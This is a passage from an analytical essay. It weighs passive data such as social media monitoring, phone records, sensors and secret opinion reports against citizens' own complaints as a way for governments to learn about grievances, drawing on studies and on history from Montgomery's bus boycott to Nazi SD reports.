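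Meng's formula partly favours surveillance, because the error from selection disappears as the share of the population recorded approaches 100 per cent. Meng compared official records covering 80 per cent of a population with a 1 per cent survey that had a 60 per cent response rate. For a population the size of the American electorate, he thought the records would probably be more trustworthy, but at 50 per cent coverage he was no longer confident. A travel-card system that registers nearly every journey may therefore count journeys better than any survey could. But the formula assumes that the recorded values are correct, and a travel card doesn't record what the passenger thinks of the journey. Online posts do contain opinions, but on most local subjects they come from a small fraction of residents.

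### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested three online surveys against the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine, and reported the surveys' errors as of mid-May 2021.

| Survey | Typical responses | Error in uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
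| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The small survey recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them.

The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because it under-represented adults without a university degree by nearly 20 points and did not adjust for education. Those adults were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau adjusted its survey for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond for reasons that the usual categories don't capture.

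The errors grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 in May, so the trend was wrong as well as the level. This is a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made by people who use biased data, that the trend will be right even if the level is wrong. The state rankings were slightly more accurate. The correlation between the Facebook survey's ranking of states by uptake and the official one was only 0.31 in March, but rose to 0.78 by May.

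*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the larger of two surveys in India measured vaccine uptake less accurately between May and September 2021. The survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while the one with a median of 2,700 overestimated it by 14.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the team that ran one of the American surveys, accepts that big surveys don't solve every problem. But it argues that Meng's framework leaves out errors that don't come from sampling, and that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose. This is fair, since respondents can misunderstand a question or lie, and a survey that is poor at national totals may still be useful for other things. These objections give little support to social media monitoring, though. People in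 all three surveys could at least state outright that they had been vaccinated. A monitor of online posts would have had the same selection problem and would also have had to guess the answer from what people happened to write.

### Comparing posts with polls and votes

Researchers have compared social media posts with polls since at least 2010, when Brendan O'Connor and colleagues compared the tone of tweets with opinion polls over time. As Joseph and colleagues recount, later work moved from measuring tone to measuring stance toward a specific target, and in 2020 Indira Sen and two colleagues found that existing stance tools for Twitter did not work well on new data, even when the target was the same.

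Those tools are now old, but a 2021 comparison by Joseph and colleagues remains useful because it relied on human readers instead of software that a better model could replace. They had survey answers from 1,129 Americans who had also volunteered their Twitter names, so they could compare what readers inferred from a person's tweet with what that person had said in the survey.

The readers almost always recognised people who opposed Trump or supported masks or vaccines. They almost never identified anyone as neutral, although between 8 per cent of respondents (on Trump) and 44 per cent (on vaccines) had given neutral answers. Excluding neutral respondents, about 30 per cent of the people whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines, and about 25 per cent of those whose tweets seemed to oppose Trump, had told the survey the opposite. The researchers had deliberately sampled similar numbers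 of supporters and opponents. Opponents of masks and vaccines were rarer among the general public, so the share of such mistakes would probably be smaller there.

Some of these people had changed their minds, since most of the tweets came well after the surveys. But respondents' later survey answers contradicted their earlier ones much less often than their tweets did, so changes of mind can't explain all the mismatches. The mismatches also leaned consistently liberal, as Twitter itself did in those years, and some users may have been unwilling to post an unpopular view.

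Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tweet about a subject only once they have made up their minds, or when some event prompts them. If so, a government would hear mostly from people who had already taken sides on the minibus, and would learn little from posts while people were still undecided and the plan was easy to change.

Polls can also be inaccurate, so when sentiment analysis and a poll disagree, the poll may be wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the actual vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The surveys' estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, and 29 of the 34 differed significantly from the actual rate.

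An election is a better test because estimates can be checked against the official count. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) reports the best result so far for estimating opinion from social media without asking anyone. Its system uses a language model to infer who X users are and how they will vote from their recent posts and images. It then estimates the preferences of each type of person and weights each type by its share of the population. For the 2024 US presidential election, the final poll used 1,054 users and closed ten days before the vote. It predicted the winner correctly in 50 of the 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia), gave Trump a 65 per cent chance of winning, and had less bias at state level than most established pollsters.

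Cerina published his polls during the campaign, so he could not have adjusted them afterwards. Assuming that every state would vote as it did in 2020 would have got 45 out of 51 right, so his 50 is less impressive than it looks. The result also covers only one election, and Cerina evaluated it himself. Still, a carefully adjusted sample of about a thousand users did well where millions of unadjusted posts might have failed, roughly as Meng's identity would predict.

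Presidential elections are unusually well suited to this, though. Millions of people post about them, the choice is between two known candidates, and forecasters can check their adjustments against earlier results from every state. The council has no earlier vote on minibuses to check against.

### Comments addressed to officials

The nurse wrote her post for her friends, who know where she works and when her shift starts. She would have to explain that at a council meeting. Two studies of American city councils show what people say when they address officials directly.

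For *What does the public want their local government to hear?*, Ge, Krupnikov and colleagues (2025) collected 1,559 public comments from 259 meetings in 15 Michigan cities during 2023. The average comment was about 350 words long and lasted over two minutes. In nearly 90 per cent of the comments, speakers asked the council to do something, or at least to pay attention to a problem. For example, one speaker asked the council to refuse a zoning request, explained that the courts had ruled against that kind of zoning, and pointed out a lawful way to approve the same building. A stance detector would record this comment as "against", leaving out what the speaker objected to, why, and the solution the speaker offered the councillors.

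Speakers also turned general concerns into specific requests. At a meeting in Ann Arbor on 18 December 2023, 45 of the 51 comments were about a ceasefire in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. A city council can't bring about a ceasefire, but it can pass a resolution, and the speakers demanded one.

This does not show that 88 per cent of Ann Arbor residents wanted a resolution. The 15 cities have about 570,000 residents in total, so the comments amount to fewer than three per thousand residents in a year, and earlier research on housing found stark demographic differences between people who comment and their neighbours. Meng's identity applies to comments at council meetings as well as to posts online. Public comments may well be a worse measure than posts of how many people hold a view, but they show a council much more clearly what the complaint is.

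Software can help with reading speakers' comments. Ge and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten common local concerns, such as housing and policing, and ten broader ones, such as racism and affordability. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real, up to a maximum of 1. The best type of model averaged 0.76 on the local concerns and 0.81 on the broader ones, while a simple word-frequency method scored only 0.32 and 0.49. Many of the remaining mistakes came from missing context. For example, one speaker supported "EC4" without explaining it because earlier speakers already had.

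Before software can analyse the sentiment of public comments, it has to find them. *PUBLICSPEAK* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in recordings of meetings where officials do most of the talking. In the seven cities studied, between 1 and 15 per cent of remarks were public comments. The system used both the words and the structure of a meeting, such as residents' tendency to speak rarely but at length. It scored 0.84, against 0.63 for a trained model that had only the text and 0.44 for GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, working without training examples. In cities absent from its training data, the system's score fell to 0.69. Some problems arose because speakers forgot to turn on their microphones or the transcription software occasionally invented words.

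After sorting the comments by topic, Xu and colleagues noticed an unexpected number about governance in the city of Jackson, which led them to discover a bitter contest for mayor that local news had covered only lightly. They think the volume of comments was an early sign that the race would be close, though they saw this in hindsight. Here automatic analysis helped outsiders find something they had not thought to look for, and it could do so because residents had spoken at the meetings.

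### What a better model would change

Suppose the council buys a model that never misreads a post. It detects the nurse's sarcasm, infers that the soaked passenger wants the minibus, and works out what "EC4" means from the rest of the transcript. Sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so the total needs no correction. Models have been getting closer to this for years, and much of the older evidence about misread posts is out of date or soon will be.

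The same model would still put Trump on 47.5 per cent if given Meng's 2.3 million responses. It could not detect neutral people who had posted nothing. Where residents hide their views or someone floods the platform with fabricated posts, it would accurately measure the sentiment in the posts but not residents' opinions. Every successful correction in these studies used outside information: an election result, an official vaccination count, or known population shares. Most local grievances have no such count, so the council would have to survey a random sample of residents.

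## What do passive data catch that complaint misses?

People who complain can be as unrepresentative as people who post. If residents of one district report 50 fallen branches and residents of another report 10, the second district may have fewer branches down, or fewer of its residents may bother to tell the council. It doesn't seem possible to tell which from the reports alone, so passive data look most attractive in cases like this.

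### Who reports a fallen tree

New York's 311 service, which takes requests for help with non-urgent problems, receives over three million reports a year. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to measure under-reporting without any outside data. They rely on repeat reports. Once somebody has reported a broken branch, the city knows that it exists, and the speed at which other people report the same branch shows how readily residents of that area report things. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

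reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days between the first report and the inspection

The first report doesn't count towards the rate, because a branch that nobody reports never enters the data at all.

Suppose that residents of two districts each report ten branches, and that each branch then waits ten days for an inspector. That makes 100 branch-days per district. If people file 20 repeat reports in the first district and 5 in the second, the rates are 0.2 and 0.05 a day. The average wait for a first report is 1 divided by the rate, or 5 days in the first district and 20 in the second. The same model gives the chance that nobody reports a branch within a given time:

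chance of no report = e^(−rate × days)

If neighbours drag away any branch that nobody has reported after ten days, the city never hears of 14 per cent of the branches in the first district and 61 per cent in the second. Ten reported branches therefore represent a total of about 12 in the first district and 25 in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They estimate that a hazardous tree in poor condition is first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens, and that damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, is first reported after 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods report similar problems three times as fast as others, and reporting is faster where more residents are white, well paid or university-educated. Neighbourhoods that reported faster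 had slightly fewer reported incidents per tree, a measure the city might easily have used instead.

The researchers could test the method on Tropical Storm Isaias, which reached New York on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had come down. When they grouped the incidents by predicted reporting delay, the correlation between the average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For single incidents it was only 0.20. The parks department can therefore learn which neighbourhoods are slow to report, but not how long a particular tree has been lying there.

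Counting from when the problem arose, the city took a median of about two days to deal with the most dangerous trees in Manhattan and about 14 days in Queens. Slow reporting explains only part of such gaps. Residents of the Bronx reported quickly and still waited a long time, so a sensor on every tree would not have helped them much.

This weakens the case for passive data a little, because Liu and colleagues corrected the complaints using only other complaints. The parks department was considering sending inspectors to areas where people report slowly, which requires no surveillance of residents. But their correction works only for public problems that strangers come across independently. It does not easily handle bed bugs in a flat, because the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other. It also cannot recover a complaint that the service turned away. Tang (2026), in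 *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, describes calling 311 with a question about a city identity card and learning that no case could be opened because the system had no category for it.

### Finding the poor in Togo

Hunger is also a private problem. In April 2020, when Covid restrictions stopped many people in Togo from working, the government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi. The government had no register of household incomes, and the last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. Anyone could say they were poor, but officials had no quick way to check. They first paid informal workers around the capital, using the occupations listed in the voter register to identify them.

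Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped extend the programme to the countryside:

1. They used estimates of wealth from satellite images, one for each square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units.
2. They surveyed a representative sample of phone subscribers about their living standards and matched the answers to records of how each person used the phone.
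3. They trained a machine-learning model on these matched records and used it to estimate the poverty of every other subscriber.
4. The programme had money for 29 per cent of people in the chosen areas, so it gave priority to those with the lowest estimates.

The researchers then compared this with other ways of choosing. The table gives each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 per cent it would have missed.

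| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Means test based on a full household register | Not tested | 37% |

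In the rural programme, phone records identified poor people better than anything else the government could have used at the time, but they still missed more than half of the poorest. The researchers had no consumption data for the rural comparison, so they estimated who was poor with a formula that captures only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. For a national programme, a complete household register would have been considerably more accurate, but Togo didn't have one.

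Novissi was only partly passive. The rural comparison alone drew on a phone survey of 8,915 people, and beneficiaries had to register by phone themselves. People without access to a mobile phone could not receive the money. The survey answers also went out of date. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area. To keep using phone records, a government would have to keep interviewing people.

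*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of identifying poor households in southern Bangladesh, using a census of about 106,000 households and detailed consumption surveys of 5,000. A means test based on household surveys was clearly the most accurate. Phone records came second, ahead of neighbourhood meetings at which 12 to 25 residents decided together which households were worst off. Phone records were also cheap, and the paper estimates that they would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes, namely those with little money and many households to screen.

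Passive data did better here than something close to articulated voice, but the comparison measured accuracy by household consumption. The meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers. If the neighbours had good reasons for that besides low spending, the comparison treated choices based on their knowledge as errors.

The Togo team also tested whether phone records could show that the money had helped. *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, from the research centre J-PAL, reports that 27,673 eligible people received cash from November 2020, while 21,410 others received it only after the evaluation. In interviews, the first group reported better food security and mental health and rated their own economic status higher, though the gains were small (0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations). A model trained on data from before the programme detected no meaningful effect on any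 of these. After the researchers retrained it on the final survey, it detected less than half the improvement in mental health found in the interviews and still gave no reliable estimate for food security.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, the paper on this trial, notes that related methods had accurately predicted wealth and consumption in Togo when used to compare people at a single point in time. Detecting a change in the same person is harder, especially if the change is small. Phone records could therefore help the government decide whom to pay, but it needed surveys to learn that people were eating better.

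### What people keep to themselves

Data can reveal things that people have strong reasons not to tell the authorities. The White House's *Big Data* (2014) describes a US Department of Defense pilot in which software searched official and commercial databases and social media for information on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors with security clearances. Investigators normally re-examined people with "secret" clearances every ten years and those with "top secret" clearances every five. For 21.7 per cent of the people in the pilot, or about 730, the software found damaging information that had arisen since their last investigation and that nobody had reported. The department suspended or revoked the clearances of 99 people over matters such as serious debt, drug abuse and domestic abuse.

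Few of those 99 would have volunteered the information, since it could cost them their jobs, and interviewing them more often might not have helped. But about six in seven of the people flagged kept their clearances, so much of what the software found was probably minor. Some of the records may also exist because somebody spoke up. Domestic abuse usually appears in a database because a victim or a neighbour called the police, and where nobody dares to call, the search may find nothing.

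### Boston's bumps

Street Bump, an app that Boston developed from 2011, shows what sensors add and what they can miss. According to the Volpe Center's *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014), a driver starts the app and puts the phone in a cup holder or on a mount. The phone's motion sensor detects each jolt, and its GPS records the location. When enough phones register a bump at the same spot, the city sends someone to look.

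Boston residents mostly complained about potholes, but potholes made up only 8 per cent of the obstacles that the Street Bump app detected, while sunken manhole covers and similar castings made up 35 per cent. The city then worked with utility companies to repair 1,250 of the worst covers, according to the City of Boston's *Street Bump*. Complaints would have been slow to reveal this pattern, because a driver who hits a sunken cover probably takes it for a pothole or an ordinary bad road. However, residents may have reported potholes more often because potholes did more damage, which a count of bumps doesn't measure.

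The app became better known as an example of how big data could magnify inequality, which is how the researcher Kate Crawford used it in a talk reported in *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality* (Reich, 2013). Poor and elderly people were less likely to own smartphones, so the city might have ended up repairing the streets where wealthier people drove. According to the White House account, the developers saw the problem before the launch and first gave the app to the city's road inspectors, who cover all districts equally. The public's data came later, as a supplement. People often describe the bias as something that happened, but Boston avoided it by paying inspectors to drive down every street, which made the data more like an inspection than a by-product of ordinary life.

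Other users of phone data have not always had that option. During the Covid pandemic, researchers found that smartphone location data under-represented people over 65 and people who weren't white, and most of all people in both groups, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported. Officials who used such data to decide where to offer tests or vaccines could have overlooked some of the people at greatest risk.

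A survey that covers every street still records only the kinds of problem it was designed to find. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compared 14 years of 311 reports from Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighbourhood, with a scan of its roads by a vehicle carrying cameras and laser sensors. Only 79 of 1,000 sampled reports were within 50 metres of a defect the scan detected. That number exaggerates the disagreement, because a single recent scan could not show potholes the city had filled years ago. The kinds of problem each source recorded are more informative. Of the 4,856 defects in the scan, 64 per cent were cracks, which residents rarely report although engineers treat them as early signs of decay. Residents reported missing signs and cars blocking their driveways, which a pavement scanner is not designed to detect.

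### When passive data do better

Passive data are likely to do better than complaints when somebody has already defined the problem, it leaves a measurable trace, and the data cover the people it affects. A flat without heating in January could meet all three conditions. The city can define the problem as a temperature below a set limit, and a cheap thermometer can record it. If every rented flat has one, the city will also find out about flats whose tenants are too frightened to complain. It will find out on the first cold night, whereas even tenants willing to complain may wait a week.

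The definition limits what the thermometer can detect. It will register a broken boiler, but not damp or a landlord who threatens to evict anyone who asks for repairs. A low reading may also mean that a tenant has turned the heating off because she can't afford the gas bill, and she needs different help from a tenant whose boiler is broken.

Coverage is the easiest condition to lose. If landlords may refuse the thermometers, those with the coldest flats have the most reason to refuse. The average reading will then be too high, and by Meng's formula, adding thermometers in the flats of willing landlords will do little to correct it.

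## Can behaviour show why people are discontented?

A flat may be cold because the boiler is broken or because the tenant can't afford the gas, and the gas meter might show which. Economists have a general method for inferring what people want from what they do, and a government that hoped to do without citizens' complaints would have to rely on something like it.

### From choices to wants

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938. Economists then explained what people bought by their utility, a ranking of satisfactions that nobody could observe. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, presents Samuelson's idea as a bold challenge to that doctrine. Its aim, according to *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics*, was to make economics an empirical science by removing psychological concepts of this kind. Samuelson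 started instead from purchases and prices:

- A buyer reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y by buying x when y would have cost no more. In symbols, p·x ≥ p·y, where p stands for the prices at the time.
- A consistent buyer who has done this never buys y when she could afford x.

Suppose a passenger spends £20 a week on travel. When a bus ride costs £2 and a taxi £4, she takes six buses and two taxis. Two buses and four taxis would also have cost £20, so her choice reveals that she prefers the first combination. Then the bus fare drops to £1, the taxi fare rises to £4.50, and she switches to two buses and four taxis. This again costs £20, although her old combination would now cost only £15. Her two choices contradict each other, so something other than prices must have changed. Perhaps a man at the bus stop has begun to frighten her. The method can detect that her choices are inconsistent,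 but it cannot identify the man as the reason.

Amartya Sen disputed the assumption that people's choices match their preferences. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two prisoners separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both keep quiet out of a sense of duty, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that neither wanted the shorter sentence. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen distinguished two motives that can lead to the same act. A person acts from sympathy if someone else's suffering upsets her and she would feel better if it stopped. She acts from commitment if she thinks the suffering is wrong and tries to stop it even if that makes her worse off. Someone who gives up a convenient bus ride may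 be acting from either motive, or she may just like walking.

People's choices also show nothing about options they were never offered. Sen accepted that behaviour is a major source of information, and for animals perhaps nearly the only one. But he thought economists had underestimated how hard it is to learn about people from what they do, and had exaggerated the difficulty of learning by talking to them.

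### Montgomery's buses

Montgomery City Lines, the bus company in Alabama's capital, kept the kind of records Samuelson's observer would want. The Alabama Department of Archives and History's *Monthly operating reports for Montgomery City Lines, Inc* cover 1955 and 1956 and compare each month's revenue, miles driven and revenue per mile with the same month the year before. The figures drop sharply from December 1955, and someone has written the decreases in red pencil.

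On 1 December, police arrested Rosa Parks, a seamstress, for breaking the segregation rules. Black residents began a bus boycott on 5 December, the day of her trial, and most Black passengers stayed away. UPI (1955) quoted a description of the first day as "90 per cent effective". A competent analyst would not have mistaken this for an ordinary loss of custom, because fares had not changed that Monday and thousands of passengers would not all have bought cars over the weekend.

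An earlier loss of passengers was much harder to interpret. By May 1954, more and more Black residents were sharing lifts with neighbours. Black residents made up three-quarters of the passengers, so the company had reason to care, but a slow decline could have had several causes, and price was a serious possibility. According to Burns (1997), in *Daybreak of Freedom*, the median income of Black residents in 1949 was $1,000, less than half the citywide median.

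| Possible reason for the fall | Why it was plausible | What the company might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Fares were too high | Most Black passengers were poor | Lower the fares |
| The service was inconvenient | Buses stopped at fewer corners in Black districts than in white ones | Add buses and stops |
| Passengers had found something better | Neighbours were sharing cars | Accept the loss and run fewer buses |
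| Passengers objected to how the company treated them | The seating rules and the drivers favoured white passengers | Change the rules and discipline the drivers |

Jo Ann Robinson, president of the Women's Political Council, an organisation of Black professional women, had written to the mayor, W. A. Gayle, to tell him why Black passengers were discontented. In her letter of 21 May 1954, which Historical Thinking Matters reproduces as *Letter from Robinson to the Mayor*, she asked that Black passengers fill the bus from the back and white passengers from the front until every seat was taken. She also asked that drivers stop making Black passengers pay at the front and then get off and board again at the rear, and that buses stop at every corner in Black districts, as they did in white ones. She wrote that people were arranging lifts "to keep from being insulted and humiliated by bus drivers".

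Robinson was also pleased that buses had begun to stop at more corners in some Black districts, one of the other remedies, but she reported that the seating and boarding practices had not changed. She pointed out that the southern cities of Atlanta, Macon, Savannah and Mobile already seated passengers as she proposed. She warned the mayor that at least 25 organisations were talking about a boycott, 18 months before it happened.

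The Council had made the same three requests that March, at a hearing about a fare increase. If the city had only asked people what they thought of the increase, it would have collected opinions about fares. The Council could raise other issues there because it had gathered hundreds of complaints from Black passengers by 1953, according to the introduction to *A letter written from Jo Ann Robinson to Mayor W.A. Gayle*, another edition of the letter.

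On Christmas Day 1955 the boycotters published a longer list of grievances in two local newspapers (extracts reprinted in Constitutional Rights Foundation, 2012). On routes through mainly Black districts, the ten front seats had to stay empty even when no white passenger was on board. Some drivers took a Black passenger's fare at the front door, told the passenger to walk round to the back, and drove off before the passenger could board. The company would have recorded that fare as revenue, just as if the passenger had travelled.

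A boycotter whom Willie Lee (1956) interviewed in January mentioned the fare. She had paid the same as white passengers and boarded first, but the driver still made her give up her seat to one of them. Software that sorted complaints by keyword might well have filed hers under prices, although a lower fare would not have resolved it.

The company meanwhile responded as a business losing money might. On 9 December it announced that it would cut service to most Black districts, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery City Lines to limit service; factions fail to compromise*. The King Institute's *Montgomery City Lines faces shutdown; fare increase approved* reports that by 3 January the company was losing up to 22 cents a mile and asked the city to let it double its fares, and that the city approved an increase the next day. The New Pittsburgh Courier reported a new adult fare of 15 cents.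 These changes also made the monthly figures unreliable as evidence, because ridership, mileage and fares all changed within a few weeks, and someone reading the figures later could have blamed the loss of riders on the service cuts or the higher fare.

On 23 January the company restored normal service on three mainly Black routes. Its manager, J. H. Bagley, saw no "noticeable increase" in passengers there, according to a press report reproduced in Newsela (1956). This counts against the idea that people only wanted more buses, though one day during an organised boycott is a poor test. The boycotters had resolved to stay away until the company reached an arrangement with them, so their continued absence mostly confirmed what they had already announced.

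Montgomery also shows that what people ask for can fall short of what they want. The boycott's first demands were for courteous drivers, first-come, first-served seating within segregated sections, and Black drivers on mainly Black routes. The King Institute's *"To the Citizens of Montgomery" published* summarises a statement of 27 January in which the organisers said they were not challenging the segregation laws. As the boycott went on, the goal became an end to segregated seating. People who petition a hostile government tend to ask for what they think they can get, so a mayor who took the first demands as a full account of what Black residents wanted would have been wrong.

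Knowing the reason for the boycott did not produce a remedy either. Martin Luther King, the minister who led it, told the newspaper AFRO that the bus company had rejected all the demands and insisted that its drivers were "always courteous".

### Testing the explanations

Defenders of behavioural data can reasonably reply that monthly revenue is a very crude record, and that a modern city could collect better data and run experiments. Travel cards would show which passengers had stopped riding and when. Cameras would show people standing beside empty seats. If several explanations fit the same fall in ridership, the city could change one thing at a time and see which change brings people back.

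Suppose that 16 routes have each lost 300 of their 1,000 daily passengers. The city assigns them at random to four groups for three months, with these invented results:

| Change | Average daily passengers |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| Half fares | 740 |
| Twice as many buses | 730 |
| Half fares and twice as many buses | 770 |

Halving the fare adds 40 passengers with or without the extra buses, and the extra buses add 30 at either fare. Together they recover 70 of the 300 lost passengers. The city has learned, without asking anybody, that price and frequency explain at most a small part of the loss. But the experiment didn't include the reason the other 230 are missing.

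If someone now suggests the seating rule, the city can test it by letting passengers on four of the routes sit where they like. Since the city can test dozens of changes at once, the main difficulty is getting the seating rule onto the list, and in Montgomery the company treated that rule as a legal requirement. According to *Montgomery, Ala., Bus Boycott*, the same company ran the buses in Mobile under the seating pattern that the boycotters wanted. It could have learned a good deal by comparing the two cities, but only if someone had thought to record seating rules as a variable. An AI that read every city's by-laws might think of this unprompted, which would remove the need for a complainant in this case.

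Experiments can mislead even when they succeed. If half fares had brought back 200 passengers instead of 40, the city would probably have concluded that the fare had been the problem. But the passengers might still have hated the drivers and decided to put up with them for half the price. An experiment shows what will change behaviour, but the cheapest way to bring people back may not address their reason for leaving.

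### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies are much better placed than any city to learn from behaviour, because they can record almost everything users do on the site and run experiments on millions of them. In Twitter's randomised tests, people spent more time on the site when an algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the latest tweets from accounts they followed, so judging by their behaviour, they preferred the algorithm.

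*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets an algorithm chose for people with the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers collected, for each of 806 American users, the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, and these tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

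A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the gap. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. They then compared the users' ranking of values with the ranking in the posts, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts users followed, and −0.15 for the values the algorithm favoured when it selected among those posts.

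The accounts people followed and the posts they liked or reposted fitted their stated values fairly well. Their replies fitted much worse, with a correlation of −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to a post because they object to it. X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who writes an angry objection may receive more of what she objected to. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this mechanism directly, and their figures on users' own likes and replies come from only 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the algorithm's choices fitted Republicans' values very slightly but again went against Democrats' values.

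Asking people doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but partisanship fell mainly because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews drew out preferences that users had not written down unprompted, and users approved the resulting descriptions as accurate, but they did not prefer the feeds built from them. One difficulty was that long interviews produced many details without showing which mattered most, so a minor interest could crowd out a major one. A government that interviewed its citizens would also have to find out their priorities.

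### People who have stopped wanting

Neither behaviour nor speech will reveal a want that a person no longer has. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people come to want less because less is available, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. These people don't notice the change, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to be content.

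Sen saw the same process in long-term poverty. People who have little hope of improvement may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and then they neither protest nor say they are unhappy. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen did not believe the widows were that much healthier. They seem to have expected less of their health, or to have thought it less worth mentioning.

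The widows' own answers were misleading, so adaptive preferences weaken the case for voice as well as for behavioural data. A medical examination would have been better than either, and some passive measurements, such as death records, might have been too.

Caution is easily mistaken for adaptation, however. The economist Bina Agarwal has argued against Sen that women who appear to accept an unequal share often see the inequality clearly and comply because they have few alternatives. The Council's hundreds of complaints show that many Black passengers in Montgomery were not resigned to segregated buses, though they rode them for years and might have seemed resigned to anyone judging by ridership. A private conversation with someone they trust can bring out what people know is wrong but keep to themselves. It may bring out little from someone who has really stopped wanting anything better.

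In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently were not angry about this, because they knew no other way of living and didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they began to press local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An official who judged the district by its complaints would have thought conditions were getting worse, while a test of the water would have shown the problem years earlier.

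## How well did secret opinion reports replace open criticism in past dictatorships?

The women in Andhra Pradesh could complain to local officials. A dictatorship that punishes criticism still wants to know what people are unhappy about, and Nazi Germany and the communist states of Eastern Europe built large organisations to find out in secret. These organisations used human listeners, who mostly recorded what people said to one another. Their history shows how much a ruler can learn by overhearing what people aren't allowed to say to him.

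### Reports from the Reich

The Sicherheitsdienst (SD), the intelligence service of the Nazi Party's elite SS corps, initially looked for enemies of the regime. From 1939 its domestic office, under the economist Otto Ohlendorf, also produced secret reports called *Meldungen aus dem Reich* ("Reports from the Reich"). Editors in Berlin compiled them several times a week for a small circle of senior state and party officials, according to Kröll's *„Unser Führer ist der Heiland“* (1973). Each issue described the public mood, then problems in areas such as the economy, culture and the law.

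*Die „Wandlungen unseres Kampfes“*, a historian's account of the SD that draws heavily on files from Saxony, describes how the SD gathered its information. Every Friday, SD staff in Dresden reported on the mood where they lived and worked. The Leipzig office recruited representatives of the food trade, including the head of the bakers' guild, and asked them how to reduce shortages. Regional offices reported weekly on what had run out, including toothpaste, for which Germans were paying foreign workers 1.50 marks a tube on the black market.

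The SD also collected jokes and rumours. Staff were to trace rumours by asking each person who had passed one on where they had heard it, and Berlin expected them to reach a source after four or five interviews. In January 1943 passengers on a Leipzig tram were saying that the regional party leader had been arrested for corruption. Two days later an SD informant rang the office to ask whether it was true.

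Some informants went to the SD to complain. Friedrich Seelbach, chief pilot at the Arado aircraft works, did so in 1942 because his managers wouldn't listen to him. He reported that they were concealing shoddy work and had delivered aircraft that had caught fire on test flights. He knew whom he was telling and what he wanted done, so this was articulated voice, even though he used a secret channel. The SD could not have learned as much from a record of his movements.

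### Ohlendorf's claim

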